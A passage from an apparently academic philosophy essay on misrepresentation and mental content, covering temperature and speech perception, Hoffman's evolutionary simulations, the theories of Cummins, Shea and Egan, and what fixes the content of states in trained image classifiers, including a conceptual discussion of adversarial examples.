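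People who saw a reddish green area were wrong, because the display contained only red and green. Macpherson (2003), in *Novel Colours and the Content of Experience*, uses the case against Tye and Dretske, whose theories require the experience to represent some physical property. Nothing looks reddish green in good conditions, and it is hard to say which property the experience could represent. Tye and Dretske might say that it combines "reddish" and "greenish", as an experience of orange combines "reddish" and "yellowish", but Macpherson argues that this fails too. Either way, the error occurs only with special equipment and is of no use to anyone, so it isn't a clear case of systematic misrepresentation.

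### What the skin responds to

Akins (1996), in *Of Sensory Systems and the 'Aboutness' of Mental States*, used the sense of temperature to argue that the senses aren't much like instruments, even though this sense seems at first to be the closest thing in the body to a thermometer. Its physiology differs from the workings of a thermometer in several ways. *The Philosophy of Temperature Perception* (van Westen, 2023) reviews that physiology in detail.

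The skin's separate warm and cool receptors would make an unreliable thermometer. At a steady temperature, each type fires fastest somewhere in the middle of its range and more slowly on either side, so one firing rate can correspond to two temperatures. When the temperature changes, their firing rate overshoots for a while before it settles. The number and mixture of receptors also vary across the body, so the same cold object can feel colder on the chest than on the foot.

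Akins calls such a sense narcissistic because it is organised around what matters to the body. It seems to register how the temperature affects the body, not what the temperature is. For example, a rapid drop in temperature can be dangerous even when the skin is still warm, and the head and trunk need more protection from cold than the feet do. She concludes that many sensory states aren't about anything in the world.

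Van Westen agrees with Akins that the temperature sense serves the body's interests, but thinks it still represents temperature. When one receptor can't distinguish two temperatures, the brain can resolve the ambiguity by comparing its signal with those from other types of receptor. Experiments on mice support this. Mice can detect 1 °C of warming in the forepaw, apparently by combining signals from nerve fibres that warmth activates and others that it silences. Mice that lack a particular cold-sensitive receptor can't perceive warmth. Van Westen also thinks Akins demands too much by requiring a signal to occur when, and only when, a certain temperature is present. A weaker correlation still carries some information, and parents allow for its weakness when they test a baby's milk on the inside of the arm instead of with the hand.

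He explains the overreaction as an early warning. When the skin cools quickly, the receptors indicate how cold it is likely to become if nothing changes. If that is what they represent, the signal is true when the skin gets that cold and false when the person steps back indoors first.

Richard Gray suggests a different property, the rate at which heat passes between the skin and its surroundings. On a frosty morning, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature because metal draws heat from the hand faster. If the feeling represents temperature, it is wrong about at least one of them, and the error recurs in the same conditions, but if it represents the flow of heat, it is right about both. Van Westen doesn't think Gray's arguments show that Gray's model is better than a simpler one on which people feel temperatures. But physiology alone can't establish that the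 feeling is an error, because it shows only what the feeling varies with.

Tyler Burge responds to Akins by denying that the temperature sense represents anything. According to a review of his book *Origins of Objectivity*, he distinguishes perception, "a sensory capacity for objectified representation", from the mere registration of information. The mark of perception is constancy, the ability to represent something as the same even when its effects on the senses differ greatly. For example, a friend who walks away looks the same height even as her image on the retina shrinks. Burge thinks that the temperature sense lacks this ability, so it only registers information and can't be accurate or inaccurate. On his view, neither hand misrepresented the bowl of lukewarm water, and the person could be mistaken only in judging from one of them how warm the water was.

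On both Van Westen's and Burge's accounts, our sense of temperature is not evidence of systematic error, though for opposite reasons. But Burge can't treat every sense this way. As Dupre points out, people recognise colours in changing light and speech sounds from very different speakers, so colour vision and speech perception have the constancies that Burge requires.

### Hearing a consonant that nobody pronounced

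The consonants /b/ and /p/ both begin with closed lips and differ mainly in voice onset time, the delay between the release of air and the start of vocal cord vibration. English speakers tend to hear a delay of up to about 30 milliseconds as /b/ and a longer one as /p/. If a researcher increases the delay in small steps, people hear a series of definite /b/s and then, suddenly, definite /p/s. A sound with a delay of 28 milliseconds seems more like one with a delay of 15 than one with a delay of 32, although 28 is much closer to 32.

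Dupre doesn't think this disproves that hearing tracks something real. "Up to 30 milliseconds" is as objective a property as "freezing", and someone who hears /b/ at 28 milliseconds is correct. As with blue and purple, the only possible error is in how similar the sounds seem.

Dupre's example of altered consonants is harder to explain in this way. In rapid speech, the /d/ at the end of "could" often turns into a /b/ when the next word begins with closed lips, as in "I could make more". People nevertheless hear "could" with its usual /d/. Most misperceptions happen because poor information limits how accurate a sense can be. But Dupre argues that in this case the more accurate percept would be less useful, since hearing "coub" would make the word harder to recognise.

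If the percept represents the sound the speaker made, it is false in the same way whenever someone says such a phrase quickly. But it might represent the consonant that belongs to the word, which really is /d/. To decide between these, we could look at what else listeners conclude from what they hear. They are wrong about the sound if they believe that the speaker's tongue touched the ridge behind the teeth, but right if they conclude only that the word was "could". Since listeners mostly care about words, the second description fits ordinary listening better, though it doesn't rule out an error at an earlier stage of hearing.

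Hearing the name "Mitsubishi" involves even less error. English doesn't normally allow a syllable to begin with "ts", so English speakers hear "Mit-su-bi-shi", while Japanese speakers hear "Mi-tsu-bi-shi". No further fact about the sound makes one division correct and the other mistaken. Dupre takes such cases to show that the mind imposes its own categories on speech, and uses them to develop a different account of what these states are for.

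### Wrong numbers and steep hills

Errors are easier to identify when people answer in numbers, because numbers have agreed meanings. Véronique Izard and Stanislas Dehaene (2008) showed adults arrays of dots too briefly to count and asked how many there were. Without guidance, people's estimates rose with the number of dots but were generally too low. The researchers then showed a reference display and said it contained 30 dots, which was true for some participants and false for others. This shifted their estimates over the whole range, not just near 30. Participants whose reference display had fewer than 30 dots gave higher estimates than before, even for much larger arrays.

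The single reference display probably changed which number words people matched with what they saw, rather than how they saw the dots. On this explanation, each person's sense of quantity rose reliably with the number of dots, and the original error was in the number words they assigned to it. This doesn't show that the sense of quantity was accurate, because if the underlying state has no numbers attached to it, there may be no particular number of dots for it to represent correctly or incorrectly.

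People seem to overestimate how steep hills are. In 1995 Dennis Proffitt and his colleagues asked people to estimate the slope of hills on a university campus. On average, people judged a 5° hill to be about 20° and a 10° hill to be about 30°. They made similar errors when they adjusted a visual model of the slope, but were much closer when they tilted a board with a hand they couldn't see. Proffitt inferred that people consciously see hills as too steep but that a separate process guides their actions more accurately. In later experiments with Mukul Bhalla, people gave higher estimates when they wore a heavy backpack.

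Frank Durgin and his colleagues challenged much of this. In one experiment, they told some participants that the backpack held equipment for measuring muscle activity, and the weight no longer affected those participants' estimates. This suggests that others had raised their estimates because they guessed what the experiment was about. Durgin also argued that the tilting board was accurate only by luck, since people misjudge the angle of their own hands too.

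Durgin's group asked people to judge whether a surface was closer to horizontal or to vertical, which requires no numbers. People put the halfway point at roughly 35° instead of 45°. The bias therefore arises before people choose a number, and Durgin didn't attribute it merely to misuse of the word "degrees".

This is the best evidence here of a systematic error in perception. As with the angles that Rubner discusses, reassigning the content of a single state wouldn't remove the error, because 35° isn't halfway between flat and upright whatever the state means. Durgin has suggested that the error is useful, because exaggerating small slopes lets people distinguish them more finely, and most ground people walk on slopes gently.

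The error is therefore stable, widespread and probably helpful, so it meets most of Mendelovici's criteria for a clear case. But people recognise horizontal and vertical well. An information-based theory could allow for the error if it let those judgements help fix the meaning of judgements of other slopes, but not if it took each state separately and assigned it whatever slope usually produced it.

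### Does evolution favour useful perceptions over true ones?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman makes the much broader claim that evolution gave people perceptions of objects, colours and even space that help them survive without resembling reality. He compares perception to a computer's desktop, where a blue icon in the corner of the screen is useful although the file it stands for is neither blue nor in a corner.

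Part of his argument comes from computer simulations that he published with Justin Mark and Brian Marion in 2010. Simulated creatures compete for territories that contain different amounts of a resource. Some perceive how much of the resource a territory contains, while others perceive only how much the territory would benefit them. In many versions of the game, the creatures that perceive only the benefit drive the others to extinction.

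A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a territory holds between 0 and 100 units of water, with every amount equally likely. The benefit to a creature peaks at 50 when there are 50 units and falls evenly to 0 at either extreme. A creature that sees only two colours must choose between two territories. If it sees more than 50 units as green and less as red, its vision is no help, because green and red territories are equally good on average. If it sees 25 to 75 units as green and everything else as red, it can do better than chance by choosing green. The table gives the average benefit in this world and in one where the benefit equals the amount of water.

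| What the creature can distinguish | Moderate amounts are best | More is always better |
|---|---|---|
| More or less than 50 units | 25 | 62.5 |
| Moderate or extreme amounts | 31.25 | 50 |
| All four quarters of the range | 31.25 | 65.6 |

The middle column supports Hoffman, but only because the benefit of water rises and then falls as the amount increases. When more water is always better, the creature that perceives the amount wins. Hoffman's creatures also have only one task, whereas real animals need different things at different times, so a thirsty animal and a flooded one should choose different territories. In 2022 Marlene Berke and her colleagues simulated creatures whose goals changed while their perception stayed the same, and found that selection favoured accurate perception. Manolo Martínez has argued for a similar conclusion.

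The bottom row of the table shows a further problem. A creature that perceives the amount more finely does as well as its rival in the first world and better in the second, if it learns which amounts are good for it. Hoffman can answer that finer senses use more energy, which his simulations sometimes include. But then the truthful creature loses because its senses use more energy, not because they are truthful. Hoffman, Chetan Prakash and others later proved a more general theorem that natural selection is very unlikely to favor accurate perception if every possible relation between resources and benefits is equally likely. Critics reply that in nature similar amounts of water usually have similar benefits, so the possible relations aren't equally likely.

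Even when the useful creature wins, it isn't obviously misperceiving anything. When it sees green, the territory contains between 25 and 75 units of water and is worth having. Green covaries perfectly with both facts. On any theory that fixes content by covariation or by what selection favoured, green means something like "a moderate amount" or "good for me", and the perception is true. It would be false only if green meant "a large amount", and nothing in the simulation gives it that meaning.

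## Can content be fixed by something other than what a state tracks?

In Hoffman's simulation, green could be false only if something other than its covariation with water gave it content. Several philosophers have proposed candidates. A good test of their proposals is the kind of case that Mendelovici used against information-based theories, in which a state is false every time it is used but still helps its owner. RED would be such a state if nothing were coloured. It also matters whether a proposal can explain content in natural terms, since the prospect of doing so was an attraction of tracking theories.

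### A map of Turin in Lyon

Suppose a visitor to Lyon buys a map of Turin in a cover marked "Lyon" and uses it to find her way around. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, would describe her mistake as a mismatch between the map's content and its target. The map's content is the layout of Turin, because a representation has its content in virtue of its structure. Its target is Lyon, the city she is using it to represent. The same map would be correct if she used it to represent Turin.

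Cummins says he is tired of the disjunction problem, so he starts with a theory of error and asks what content must be like for error to be possible. He concludes that whatever determines what a representation is true of must be independent of whatever determines what it is applied to.

Cummins's main example is a chess program that needs a diagram of the board as it would stand after a certain series of moves. It builds a diagram of a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects one of the moves. The diagram represents the stalemate accurately and is an error only because the program needed a diagram of something else. Cummins uses the term "intender" for a mechanism whose job is to represent a particular thing. One intender in a chess program might store diagrams under the name CURRENT_POSITION, and the program would then treat whatever it found there as the current board.

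Error in this sense differs from falsehood. People recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and also more easily in pronounceable nonwords. In an exam, a student who remembers only the part about words may choose it as the best description of the effect, and this answer misses its target even though it is true.

The map can also be wrong but useful. In both Turin and Lyon, a large station lies south of the centre and a big river runs to the east. A visitor to Lyon who used the Turin map only to find the station and the river could be wrong about every street corner for years and still catch her trains. In *More about Error*, a later chapter of the same book, Cummins distinguishes a representation's accuracy from its effectiveness. Someone who represents mass as weight may make a large error, but it does no harm if she only wants to know which of two nearby objects has more mass.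 Cummins objects to any theory that uses some natural condition to pick out the correct uses of a representation and then identifies its content with whatever it is applied to in those uses. Mendelovici makes much the same complaint about nonsemantic success.

Some errors are unavoidable because the available representations can't express the truth. Cummins calls these forced errors. For example, the Fahrenheit scale can't represent ratios of temperature, since 80 °F isn't twice as hot as 40 °F. Colour vision may have a similar limitation, since surfaces whose colours look alike, such as blue and purple, don't always have similar reflectances. If the job of colour vision is to represent how similar reflectances are, it gets this wrong in every generation, even if it helps people find fruit. Cummins's theory therefore seems to allow errors that are both stable and useful. These errors count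 as misrepresentation, provided that the term describes how a representation is used and not the representation itself.

### Structure fits too many things

Two things have the same structure (are isomorphic) if we can pair their parts so that the relations among the parts of one match the relations among the parts of the other. But we have to choose which parts and relations to count. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, points out that a map of Chicago could match the city's streets or its elevations, and that with enough freedom in the choice, anything matches anything. Ryder makes the same objection to resemblance theories in general, using the example of an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system. Someone who turns the model Earth to its position two months from now can read off where Venus will be. But an indefinite number of other things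 share the structure that makes this possible, so the structure alone can't make the orrery a model of the planets.

If only natural relations count, such as distance and adjacency, no simple pairing would turn the map of Turin into a map of Lyon. But this restriction doesn't help with the slipped thermometer. Its readings keep the right relations to one another, so the structure fits equally well whether "25" stands for 25 °C or for 20 °C. A state like RED, taken by itself, may have hardly any structure, and Cummins grants that a detector that simply lights up has very little content of its own. On his theory, any error in colour vision is more likely to be in how the colours seem to be related than in seeing a tomato as red.

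Millikan thinks we need a definite rule for reading a representation, and that the rule comes from whatever mechanism is designed to use it. If a bee's dance turns by 20°, the direction of the nectar turns by 20°, and this rule holds because other bees have found nectar by following it. Cummins does not make content depend on the user, so a representation can be correct even if it is upside down for its user and the user breaks down trying to follow it. Millikan finds this peculiar. But if Cummins accepted her rule, past success would again help to determine content, and a slipped plate that everyone had adjusted to would no longer be wrong.

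*Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* is closer to Millikan's position, arguing that a shared structure contributes to content only if it is used, and therefore usable. *Representation and unexploited content* argues instead that a representation can have content that its owner cannot yet use, and that teleosemantics can't account for this. Cummins's discussion of Galileo suggests an example. Galileo drew figures in which one side stood for time and another for velocity, so the area stood for the distance travelled. When the acceleration was uneven, one side became a curve, and the standard geometry of the day could not compare the resulting areas, although they still represented distances. This is a good example of content that nobody could exploit, but because Galileo had already decided what the sides stood for, it doesn't show that a structure can have a definite content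 before anything determines how to read it.

Targets also need an explanation. Cummins explains them by functions, which could come from natural selection, so the old disputes about content become disputes about targets. The target of a frog's visual system could be small, dark, moving things or food. If the function of colour vision is to make the edges of objects visible, similarities between reflectances aren't its target, so it doesn't misrepresent them. Millikan argues that her theory already combined structure with function, and that much of the difference between her and Cummins is terminological.

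### Content that explains success

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) starts from the fact that scientists use content to explain how an animal or a machine succeeds at a task. For Shea, a task is roughly an outcome that a system can produce in varied circumstances and tends to produce because of natural selection, learning or the outcome's past contribution to the system's survival. A state's content is the condition whose correspondence with that state directly explains this success. The correspondence may be a correlation or a shared structure.

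The rat's brain provides an example of shared structure. Its hippocampus contains cells that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so a resting rat's brain can run through a route before the rat takes it. The pattern of links among the cells corresponds to the layout of the maze, which helps explain how the rat finds a short way to food. This correspondence counts towards content only if the rat's brain uses it.

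Shea's account allows some stable and useful errors. Suppose a rat's cells lack a link between two places that are joined by a gap in the wall, and a cat often waits on the far side. The rat never uses the gap and so lives longer. Its map counts as wrong about that corner because the rest of the map is accurate enough to determine what a missing link means. But if all the links were wrong, the layout of the maze would no longer explain the rat's success, and nothing would make the links represent which places are joined. The account therefore rules out a sense that has always been useful and always false. Like the theories Mendelovici criticised, it implies that RED represents reflectance.

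Dupre uses Shea's view to criticise the claim that all colour experience is false. Shea holds that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. But if nothing is coloured, seeing a banana as yellow is no more accurate than hallucinating it as blue, so accuracy can't explain why the first experience is more useful. Mendelovici can reply that the first is useful because bananas reliably cause it. This reply is fair, but it requires conceding that the truth or falsity of the content doesn't explain the success.

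Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, give a good reason to connect misrepresentation with failure. In their example, a student named Alice waits at a stop for the 9:05 bus to the university, unaware that the company cancelled the service the day before. Waiting won't get her there, so either she is irrational or she misrepresents her situation. She seems perfectly rational, so she must be misrepresenting it. They also argue that learning from mistakes requires representation, because the learner succeeds more often as its representations become more accurate. If an error never caused a failure, its owner would have nothing to learn from, and an observer would have much less reason to suspect the error.

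Shea's account also implies that the thoughts of a creature with no history, such as Swampman, have no content at first. They could acquire content as he learned and survived.

### Content that comes from experience

Terence Horgan and John Tienson, in a 2002 paper, and Mendelovici, in a 2018 book, hold that content comes fundamentally from what it is like to have a conscious experience. This view is called phenomenal intentionality. When someone looks at a tomato, its skin seems to have a simple red quality. On this view, the experience attributes that quality to the tomato because of how the experience feels, regardless of what it covaries with or how it helped anyone's ancestors. If nothing has the quality, every such experience is false, however useful it may be. The view therefore counts a clean case as misrepresentation without any special treatment.

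The view also allows massive error. Horgan and Tienson argue that two creatures with exactly the same experiences share a basic kind of content, whatever their surroundings. A brain that had always been in a vat but had experiences just like the forester's would therefore seem to see trees in the same sense she does, and it would be wrong all its life.

Unconscious states are a problem for this view. Dupre gives the example of "Asher wants to dance". Many linguists think that "dance" has an unpronounced subject, and that a listener's mind represents this subject in working out who would dance. But listeners aren't conscious of it. A defender could say that the unconscious state gets its content from conscious states that it helps to produce, such as the thought that Asher would dance. This may work for some cases, but that thought doesn't contain anything like a silent subject either. Alternatively,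 the defender could say that unconscious states only carry information and don't represent. Then the process that turns "coub" back into "could" before we hear it would not misrepresent anything, and the theory would not apply to many states that psychologists call representations.

The second objection is that the view explains content by something at least as hard to explain. Cummins argues that we shouldn't define representation in mental terms, because cognitive scientists use representation to explain the mind. A defender can answer that the view isn't circular if consciousness doesn't depend on representation. But then the view takes consciousness as an unexplained starting point, and there is no agreed account of how consciousness arises from physical processes. Defenders may think this is acceptable if the alternatives get the content of colour experience wrong.

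We also may not be able to tell what an experience attributes to an object by attending to how it feels. Brown and Cohen disagree about whether colours seem to be relations to a perceiver, though both have presumably attended carefully to their experience of colour. The theory could still be true, but this disagreement weakens the evidence that colour experience attributes a simple quality that nothing has.

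Georges Rey tries to reach a similar conclusion about colour without appealing to consciousness. On Dupre's account, Rey holds that our states represent colours because they would track real colours if we ever encountered any. Dupre objects that we have no particular reason to believe this, since our visual systems evolved to respond to the physical stimuli actually present. Mendelovici made a similar objection to the suggestion that it might be a law that redness causes RED.

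### Categories that the mind supplies

Dupre agrees that the categories of colour and speech come largely from the perceiver, but he does not conclude that colour and speech perception are false. He begins with conditions for saying that an animal represents its surroundings. Its behaviour must vary in ways that features of the world beyond its senses can explain but what reaches its senses cannot. The bacterium *E. coli* does not qualify, because the chemicals that touch its receptors are enough to explain why it moves differently in different chemicals. When someone picks up a cup, however, the image on the retina could equally well come from a small cup nearby or a larger one further away, so only the actual distance explains why the hand goes to the right place.

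In Dupre's view, the brain processes colour and speech in much the same way as distance, forming internal states by regular rules and using them to guide behaviour. But the colour and speech states, unlike those for distance, don't seem to serve to match anything in the world. He tentatively suggests that we ask separately what the brain computes and why. The reason in the case of distance is that the states match real distances, while the reason in the case of colour may be that the eye is wired in a certain way, or that differences in colour help us pick out objects.

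Efficiency, rather than what a state tracks, may sometimes fix the state's content. For example, English speakers reject "Who did Matthieu and see at the bar?", and a proposal by the linguist Noam Chomsky suggests why. The mind has far fewer possible links to consider if it treats certain parts of a sentence as complete and doesn't link them to anything further. On this explanation, listeners aren't detecting a fault that the string of sounds had independently of them.

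If Dupre is right, colour vision is a useful way of sorting things rather than a sense that is useful despite always being wrong, so "misrepresentation" seems to be the wrong word for it as a whole. A librarian who shelves books taller than 25 centimetres separately from shorter ones isn't mistaken about the books, although nothing about books requires the line to be at 25. She can still make a mistake by putting a 20-centimetre book with the tall ones. Similarly, someone who hears "pin" as "bin" because of traffic noise makes a mistake by the standards of her own categories, but the categories themselves are neither true nor false.

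A drawback is that we must treat colour and shape very differently, although a tomato's redness seems to belong to it as much as its roundness does. We would also need a way to decide which other experiences belong with colour, and the feeling of heaviness is a difficult case. Dupre doesn't claim to have a finished theory, but he expects a solution to combine several approaches, possibly including a theory of content that allows widespread misrepresentation. He knows of no existing proposal that explains both what gives states like RED their content and how that content helps explain behaviour.

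### Content as a gloss

Dupre's suggestion draws on the work of Frances Egan. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the physical state that causes behaviour, from its content. In an adding machine, for example, one electrical state leads to another, and we describe the process as adding 7 and 5 to get 12. As Dupre summarises her view, a mental state's role in the brain's computations makes it the state it is. Its relations to the environment can help explain what a person does, but they aren't part of what makes it that state. Content about the environment is therefore partly a gloss, a description that connects the computations with what we want to explain.

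The two greenhouses show how this might apply to systematic error. Saying that the heater was responding to false readings of 25 °C helps explain why the orchids did badly, while saying that the 25 mark stood for 20 °C helps explain why the lettuces did well. If content is a gloss, we don't have to ask which temperature the mark really represented. Similarly, we could say that RED represents reflectance when explaining how drivers find their cars, and that it falsely represents a simple quality when explaining why people think of colour as they do. We can still call RED a misrepresentation, but only relative to what we are trying to explain.

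This makes it hard for content to explain anything by itself. Cummins raises a similar worry about theories that identify content with a state's role in reasoning. Suppose a chemist used valence (a number assigned to each element) merely as shorthand for which elements combine and in what proportions. Citing the valences of oxygen and hydrogen wouldn't explain why they combine. If an attribution of false content is also shorthand, it can't explain a failure either. Egan's defenders can reply that the gloss draws attention to real relations between the brain and the world, and that these relations provide the explanation.

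Michael Rescorla objects that psychologists identify mental states by what they represent, rather than adding content afterwards. This seems right about the perception of distance, where a theory would describe a state as representing an object as two metres away. It is less clear how far the objection applies to colour. Dupre points out that vision scientists wouldn't have to change their theories if colours turned out not to be reflectances, so they can apparently classify colour experiences without deciding what in the world, if anything, the experiences are true of.

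### What each account gains and gives up

The more independent content is of success, the more easily a useful state can be false, but the less its content helps to explain why it is useful. Phenomenal intentionality makes content most independent of success, and Shea's account makes it least so. Cummins hoped to avoid this trade-off by deriving content from structure, but his theory still needs something to determine how the structure is read. If past success determines this, his theory also rules out an error that a whole population has adjusted to. Dupre and Egan avoid the trade-off by not assuming that there is always a fact about whether a useful state is true.

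| Source of content | A state that seems always wrong yet useful | What the account gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, applied to a target | A lasting mismatch between content and target | A clear distinction between accuracy and usefulness | A definite content, unless something determines how to read the structure |
| Success at a task | Possible for one part of a mostly accurate system, but not for a whole sense | An explanation of success by accuracy and of failure by error | Clean cases such as colour, and content in a creature with no history |
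| The character of experience | False on every use | Clean cases and lifelong massive error | An account of unconscious states, and for now an explanation in natural terms |
| Categories that the mind supplies | A useful way of sorting things, neither true nor false as a whole | An explanation of colour and speech that doesn't make everyone wrong | A single account of how we see colour and shape |
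| An explanatory gloss | True or false depending on what we want to explain | No need to find one correct content | Misrepresentation as a fact that doesn't depend on our purposes |

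## What fixes the content of a state inside a trained neural network?

If a state's history fixes its content, as teleosemantics implies, a trained neural network should be a good place to find out what a state represents. Engineers can record every photograph used to train the network and every adjustment made to it, whereas nobody can recover the full evolutionary history of a frog's eye.

A network that classifies images starts from the brightness and colour of each dot in a photograph. It passes these numbers through layers of simple units and ends with a probability for each label, such as "cow". Each connection between units has a weight, which determines how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights are random at first, so the probabilities are worthless. Engineers then show the network photographs that people have already labelled and measure its error on each one, commonly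 as

L = −ln p

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The error is zero if p is 1, and it grows as p falls. A training program then changes every weight w slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = old w − η ∂L/∂w.

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error rises as the weight increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size. After many such steps, the network has the weights it has because they led to correct labels.

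Some philosophers regard training as a kind of selection. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the function of an arrangement of weights depends on its role in reducing error, much as natural selection gives traits their functions. The comparison seems to hold even though mutations are random and the training program always adjusts weights in the direction of lower error. A trait's function depends on why the trait lasted, not on how it first arose, and a child who learns to recognise cows doesn't do it by random changes either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise argues that functions can come from learning and design as well as from evolution, provided the internal states reliably guide successful behaviour.

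### Cows and grass

Suppose that engineers want a classifier that recognises cows, and that they train it on these 1,000 photographs:

| | Grass | No grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| No cow | 10 | 490 | 500 |

Grass predicts the label very well in this set. It may also be easier to detect than a cow, which can face in any direction or be partly hidden. Suppose the network develops an internal state, G, that is active when a photograph shows grass and inactive when it doesn't. A network that relies on G alone will label 98% of the photographs correctly.

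We can work out how training strengthens the connection from G to the output "cow". Let g be 1 when G is active and 0 otherwise, let y be 1 when the label is "cow" and 0 otherwise, and let q be the probability that the network gives to "cow". In the simplest network of this kind, each photograph changes the weight of the connection by

η (y − q) g.

If q starts at 0.5, each of the 490 photographs of a cow on grass adds 0.5η to the weight, and each of the 10 photographs of grass without a cow subtracts 0.5η. A single adjustment based on the whole set therefore adds 240η.

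Now someone shows the trained network a photograph of an empty meadow. G becomes active and the network outputs "cow". If G represents whatever it now covaries with, it correctly represents grass, but if it represents what the designers wanted the network to detect, it falsely represents a cow. The output is wrong in either case, because "cow" is an English word with its ordinary meaning. But that doesn't show that G is false, because G might represent grass accurately and the mistake might lie in the connection from grass to "cow". Similarly, the villagers who believed in caloric could have perceived heat correctly and had a false theory about it.

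The designers' aim seems a weak basis for the content of an internal state. It gives the whole classifier a purpose, as the gardener's aim gave the greenhouse heater one, but the designers had no plans for G and may not know it exists. Their aim can also differ from what training reinforced. If the people who labelled the photographs mistook yaks for cows, training strengthened the connections that led from yaks to "cow". A finished network that labels a yak as a cow then fails by the designers' standard but does what it was trained to do.

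The training history supports two readings of what G represents. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Shea in asking which outcomes reinforced a disposition. Relying on G reduced the error because grassy photographs tended to show cows, so on this approach G represents cows, much as the frog's signal means food on Millikan's theory. Neander's theory suggests instead that G represents grass, because the network was only ever sensitive to grass, as the toad's visual system was only ever sensitive to size, shape and motion.

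| What fixes G's content | Empty meadow (G active) | Cow on a beach (G inactive) |
|---|---|---|
| What G covaries with now | True: there is grass | True: there is no grass |
| Training history: what G responded to | True: there is grass | True: there is no grass |
| Training history: why relying on G succeeded | False: there is no cow | False: there is a cow |
| The designers' aim | False: there is no cow | False: there is a cow |

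The meadow raises the same disjunction problem as the horse on a dark night. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) cites Fodor's complaint that if all and only flies were small, dark, flying things, the function of detecting flies would seem biologically identical to the function of detecting small, dark, flying things. The same difficulty arises for G because the formula for the weight contains only the label, G's activity and the probability of "cow". Two descriptions of G's function that fit those numbers equally well will therefore fit the whole history of the connection.

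A defender of the "cow" reading can point to the 20 photographs that show a cow without grass or grass without a cow. In each one, the label depends on whether there is a cow, and relying on G increases the error. That is a good reason to think that the output is for detecting cows, but a weaker reason to think that G is, since a grass detector would also have been useful to a network whose task was to find cows, and would have led to the same 20 mistakes.

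### What retraining would change

In *The Problem of Misrepresentation Meets Connectionist Representations*, Cash thinks that much of the confusion comes from the names people give to states. He imagines a woman who learns to recognise kangaroos from examples in which the only other animals are walruses. The state she forms also responds to wallabies, rabbits and frogs. Cash argues that its content is a description, roughly "a beast which gets about by hopping on its back legs", rather than "kangaroo" or a long list of animals. If we had called the state "representation #7934", we wouldn't have assumed it was about kangaroos.

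His advice supports taking grass, or something vaguer such as open green country, as the content of G. It also makes error harder to find, because the woman is right about the frog and G correctly represents the meadow. But Cash's example shows how much content depends on the contrasts that training provides, which engineers can change.

Suppose the classifier is retrained on 1,000 new photographs, 500 with cows and 500 without, and half of each group shows grass. Before any adjustment, the network is right about only half of them. It still gives "cow" a probability of 0.98 whenever there is grass, so the 250 photographs of cows on grass add 5η to the weight, while the 250 of grass without cows subtract 245η. The first adjustment therefore removes 240η, as much as the first adjustment in the original training added.

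After that, G might keep following grass while another state, one that responds to heads and legs, comes to control the output. Or the weights that feed into G might change until G itself follows cows on any background. Either way, the network would have a state for which covariation, training history and the designers' aim all pointed to cows, until someone found a new way to separate them. For example, if every cow in the new set wore an ear tag, a state that followed ear tags would do just as well.

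Retraining doesn't show what G represented before. The correction comes from the labels people choose for the second set of photographs, and G's past is the same whichever they choose. If the engineers had labelled those photographs "meadow" and "no meadow" instead, retraining would have kept G and connected it to the new label. The child, by contrast, might discover a mistake herself if she tried to milk the horse.

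Fodor's doubt that learning ever clearly stops has less force here, because engineers can fix a network's weights on a known date and then deploy it. An error can then persist. Suppose a gardening company runs the original classifier on photographs of a town that has many lawns and no cows. If training gave G the content "cow", G is false every time it activates. The error may even be useful, because the company can use the output "cow" to find lawns that need mowing. This looks a lot like one of Mendelovici's clean cases.

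Whether this remains an error depends on which kinds of history count. On Shea's account, the history that counts includes what helps a system survive after training. If the company keeps the classifier running because G finds lawns, G could come to represent grass without any change to its weights. The error would disappear, as it did for the lizards that adapted to a shifted sensor. A theorist who counts only the training that set the weights can say that G is still wrong, but has to explain why later success doesn't matter.

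### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image classifiers rely partly on patterns that people can't make sense of. They were trying to explain adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. For instance, a classifier may label a photograph "cat" when it still looks like a dog to everyone who sees it. Ilyas and colleagues attributed such errors to what they called non-robust features, rather than to a malfunction. These features predict the label well in ordinary photographs, but a small alteration can add or remove them.

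Their evidence came partly from training new networks on adversarial images with the wrong labels. For example, a picture of a dog that a classifier had misclassified as a cat was labelled "cat" in the new training set. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that the new networks did well on ordinary images outside the training set, even though the training labels would look like nonsense to a person. The networks could have learned this only from patterns that also go with cats in ordinary photographs. When the researchers removed non-robust features from a training set, networks trained on it were more resistant to adversarial images but less accurate.

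In light of later work, this explanation still seems right for many adversarial images, but not for all of them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of these features are entangled with ones that people recognise, and so may be easier to interpret than they seem, while others are accidents of one data set. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial images that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one set of weights.

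Whether an adversarial image causes an error therefore depends partly on how it changes the network's output. Suppose that the altered dog contains a fine texture that usually goes with cats, and that an internal state, T, covaries with this texture. T is then in the same position as G was in the empty meadow. It correctly represents the texture if it represents what it covaries with, but falsely represents a cat if it represents whatever made it useful in training. The texture might be a better candidate than grass for part of what the network represents as a cat, because it could come from the animal's fur rather than the scenery. But the altered photograph contains the texture without a cat, so the output "cat" is still false.

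An adversarial bug is a clearer case of misrepresentation. Suppose an alteration activates T without adding the texture or anything else that predicted the labels. If training history fixes what T means, T is false here whether it means "cat" or the texture. But if a state represents whatever can cause it now, the alteration is part of what T represents, so T is still true.

### Are a language model's states about the world or about words?

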